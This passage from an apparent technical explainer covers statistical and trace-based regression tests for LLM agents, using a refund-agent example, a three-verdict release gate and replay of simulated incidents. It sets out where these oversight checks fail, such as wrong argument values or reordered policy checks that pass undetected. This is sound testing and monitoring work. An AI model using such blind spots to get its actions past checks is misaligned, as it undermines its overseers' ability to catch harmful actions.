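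For example, the old refund agent sometimes searches the help articles before it pays. Five of its runs have edit distances of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 from R, an average of 0.4. Five runs of the new version have distances of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.6.

If the change had no effect, every way of dividing these ten distances into two groups of five would be equally likely. There are 252 ways, and the second group's total is at least the observed 8 in only 6 of them. The one-sided p-value is 6/252, or about 0.024, so the increase is significant. With more runs, a program samples several thousand divisions at random instead of checking them all. Three runs of each version are too few, because they allow only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

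A team without a suitable reference trace can measure the distance between every pair of runs, then compare the distances between old and new runs with the distances among old runs. A permutation test on these distances has to shuffle the version labels of whole runs rather than the individual distances, because each run contributes to several distances.

A significant increase doesn't prove a regression, because all the extra calls in the example could be harmless searches. The test can also miss a harmful change that is no larger than the usual variation. If the old version made one extra search in 40% of its runs and the new version instead skips the policy check in 40% of its runs, both sets of distances are 60% zeros and 40% ones. The precedence rule would catch this regression.

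### Behavioural fingerprints

AgentAssay can also compare several features of the runs at once. It turns each trace into a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers that describe how often the agent used each tool, how long the trace was, how deeply calls were nested, how the agent handled errors, how long its reply was and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints f̄₁ and f̄₂ of two versions:

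T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (f̄₁ − f̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄₁ − f̄₂)

The matrix S describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Its inverse gives less weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot. For instance, if the cost fluctuates by 50% from run to run, a 10% rise has little effect on T².

A fingerprint contains tool frequencies but not the order of the calls or their arguments. Runs B and D use the same four tools as R, once each, so their fingerprints differ from R's only if a feature such as the cost or the length of the reply differs. Run A has one fewer call, which changes both the trace length and the tool frequencies.

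Bhardwaj tested the methods on simulated shopping, customer-support and programming tasks with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He uses "power" to mean the share of tests that detected a change in behaviour.

| Method | Average new runs | Average cost | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0.00 |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0.00 |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 0.86 |
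| The same, with an adjusted budget | 20.3 | $0.058 | 0.86 |
| All methods, using stored traces | 0 | $0.000 | 0.94 |

The 78% saving from the sequential test comes from the easiest possible case, in which every agent passed all its runs, so the test always stopped after 22 passes. An agent near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable would need more runs.

The power figures are harder to interpret. The pass rate stayed at 100%, so tests of the pass rate had no drop to detect and correctly scored zero. The paper describes no deliberate change to the agents in this experiment and leaves tests with artificial regressions to a later version. Without a known change, nobody can tell how many of the fingerprint alarms were correct and how many were false.

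The 100% saving applies to checks on existing runs. Stored traces are useful for testing a new rule or for representing the old version in a comparison, but according to the paper, a new version still needs new runs. For a release test, reusing the old version's traces can realistically halve the number of runs.

### A gate with three verdicts

Weber and Taneja combine exact matching with a calibrated distance. Their system finds tasks that an agent performs repeatedly and replaces the model's reasoning with a faster script. Before a script handles real requests, it must pass several checks, including a comparison of its trace with that of the version it would replace. The same comparison would suit a new version of the refund agent.

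The gate first reduces each trace to a sequence of symbols. A symbol records, for example, which tool the agent called and which argument fields the call contained, but not the values in those fields. The gate then divides the symbols into consequential ones, which stand for actions with real effects and for the results of safety checks, and procedural ones, which stand for everything else.

1. **Consequential actions must match exactly.** The new trace must have the same consequential symbols as the reference, in the same order.
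2. **The remaining calls may vary as much as before.** The gate runs the old version several times and measures its weighted edit distances from its own reference. A one-sided permutation test then checks whether the new version's distances tend to be larger. When the gate tests many candidates at once, it also limits the expected share of false alarms among its rejections.

The comparison uses a selected set of past runs that covers every type of symbol the old version has produced. The set also includes every run with an irreversible action, a triggered safety check, a refusal, a handover to a person or a human correction. About a quarter of these runs are withheld from the system that generates candidates, so it can't tailor a script to them.

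There are three verdicts:

- **PASS:** the consequential actions match, and the distances are not significantly larger.
- **DECLINE:** a consequential action differs at a labelled entry of the trace.
- **ESCALATE:** the consequential actions match but the distances are significantly larger, mostly because of procedural entries without labels.

ESCALATE exists because a strict pass-or-fail test would reject every improvement on the old version. A candidate that passes still goes through a trial in production and then needs a person's approval. If the old version varies so much that almost anything would fall within its normal range, the gate reports that it doesn't apply to that kind of task. The definitions don't cover some cases, such as a consequential difference at an entry without a label.

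The refund agent's results depend heavily on which actions count as consequential. The next table covers the case where the old version almost always repeats R, the new version almost always produces the run shown, and all the consequential entries have labels.

| Run | `refund`, `email` and `delete_record` are consequential | `check_policy` is consequential too |
|---|---|---|
| A, no policy check | ESCALATE | DECLINE |
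| B, refund before the check | **PASS** | DECLINE |
| C, two extra lookups | ESCALATE | ESCALATE |
| D, wrong amount | **PASS** | **PASS** |
| E, stops before the refund | DECLINE | DECLINE |
| F, deletes the order | DECLINE | DECLINE |

B passes in the first column because dividing the trace removes the order between the two groups of calls. B and R have the same consequential part (`refund`, `email`) and the same procedural part (`get_order`, `check_policy`). A developer can avoid this by marking every required check as consequential, or by testing the precedence rule on the undivided trace.

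D passes in both columns because the symbols contain no argument values. Weber and Taneja found the same weakness in their data. In their test, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of ten database scripts, if any, should answer a question, and filled in the values the script needed. They wrote 80 questions likely to confuse it. The system answered 50 of them with a script, and 13 of those answers were wrong.

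Weber and Taneja later worked out what the full gate could have detected in these answers, though they didn't run it on them. It would have missed 11 of the 13 errors at any threshold, for two reasons. The scripts only read data, so the exact match on consequential actions had nothing to compare and always passed. Also, nine of the 13 wrong answers came from the right script with a wrong value, and the symbols don't record values.

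In an earlier set of ordinary questions, for example, the system searched for support tickets in the category `product-category` instead of `product` and returned 0 when the correct answer was 19. The right and wrong queries produce the same sequence of symbols, so the distance between them is 0. A script also repeats itself exactly, so its normal variation is 0 too. More runs or a stricter threshold therefore can't distinguish the wrong query from the right one.

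The 13 errors in 50 answers come from deliberately difficult questions. The system made only this one error on 39 ordinary questions that it answered. As a remedy, Weber and Taneja suggest adding simple facts about arguments to the trace. For the refund agent, a symbol for "refund no larger than the payment" would distinguish R from D.

### Replaying recorded incidents

Developers can sometimes test a change to a tool's code without running the model again. Kohl and colleagues make agent tests repeatable by replacing the model with prepared replies. Chronicle, a system by Chawla and Koul, lets developers use the replies from a real failure instead of inventing them.

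Chronicle records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision that the developers have marked. A full replay returns all the recorded outputs. In a cut-point replay, some steps come from the recording while others run with new code. For the incident in which the agent used the order number as the refund amount, the test has four steps:

1. Chronicle returns the model's recorded request for the wrong amount.
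2. The current version of the refund tool runs with that request.
3. The final model step runs on the tool's new result.
4. The test checks whether the tool refused the payment.

Chawla and Koul built six such incidents. Besides the refund, they are a payment in the wrong currency, a stock order that was far too large, an email to too many people, a payment to an attacker's account and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed after the developers added a safety check. It also passed after a harmless change to the wording. A test that replayed every step from the recording failed all three versions in every incident, because it never ran the tool's code.

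The researchers then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing > with ≥. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them. Another 110 had no effect on the recorded request, so no test based on these recordings could have detected them. The other 31 affected only output that the test ignores, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes let the recorded harmful action through, but some could cause failures on other requests, since each recording covers only one.

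The six tests take 3.6 milliseconds in total and incur no model fees, so a team can run them after every code change. However, the models in these incidents were simulated, and the researchers wrote the failures, fixes and tests together. The experiment therefore shows that the method works as designed, but it doesn't measure how many real faults the method would find.

Chronicle can't test a new model or prompt from the recording alone, because the recorded replies came from the old model or prompt. Running the model live brings back the variation between runs. Chronicle checks how many times each recorded step occurs, but not the order of different steps. If new code moved the policy check after the refund, as in B, and both steps came from the recording, the replay would continue without an error. Applying the precedence rule to the replayed trace would catch the wrong order.

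### A release test for the refund agent

The following procedure applies these methods to a new model for the refund agent. The number of runs is a compromise between cost and certainty, and a company with more money at risk should use more runs.

The team prepares six requests: the broken order 118, two broken orders, a broken order that the customer also wants erased from the records, a request made after the deadline, a question about a parcel, and a second request for money the company has already refunded. Each version handles every request 20 times in a test environment, for 120 runs per version. The team alternates between versions in case the provider changes something during the test. It also runs the Chronicle tests for past incidents, and stops there if a tool has lost a safety check.

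The event mapping keeps order numbers, amounts and the results of policy checks, but drops the text of emails. The team saves one reviewed set of rules and uses it for both versions.

The team checks the test runs for prohibited calls. The agent must never delete a record, pay a refund without an earlier check that allows one for that order, refund more than the customer paid, or pay the same refund twice. One violation by the new version blocks the release. If the true violation rate is 2%, 120 runs have a 91% chance of including at least one violation. If the old version breaks the same rule just as often, keeping it in service protects nobody, and the team should instead block the prohibited call during the run.

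The agent must issue a refund when the customer is owed one, and then send an email. Even a good agent may occasionally miss one of these duties, so the team compares how often the old and new versions miss each one. It counts only the 60 runs per version in which a refund is due, because the email rule holds vacuously in the others. Suppose the email is missing in 2 of the old version's 60 runs and in 10 of the new version's. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015. With two duties to test, the Holm–Bonferroni limit for the smaller p-value is 0.025, so the team blocks the release.

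For each request, a permutation test compares the 20 old distances with the 20 new ones, again with a correction for multiple tests. If the distances have increased significantly, a person reviews the most distant runs and any run that contains a tool the old version never used. The increase doesn't block the release.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any broken prohibition | Block the release |
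| A significant rise in missed duties | Block the release |
| A possible rise, but too few runs to be sure | Run more tests up to a fixed limit, then let a person decide |
| Significantly larger distances, or an unfamiliar tool | A person reads the runs before the release |
| None of these | Release |

The reviewer's decision then becomes part of the next test. Suppose the new version has started sending 20-dollar vouchers. If the vouchers are unintentional, the team holds the release and adds `G ¬issue_voucher`, so that a later version with the same fault fails without anyone reading its traces. If they are intentional, the reviewer approves one of the new runs as a reference trace, and the team measures the next version's distances from it.
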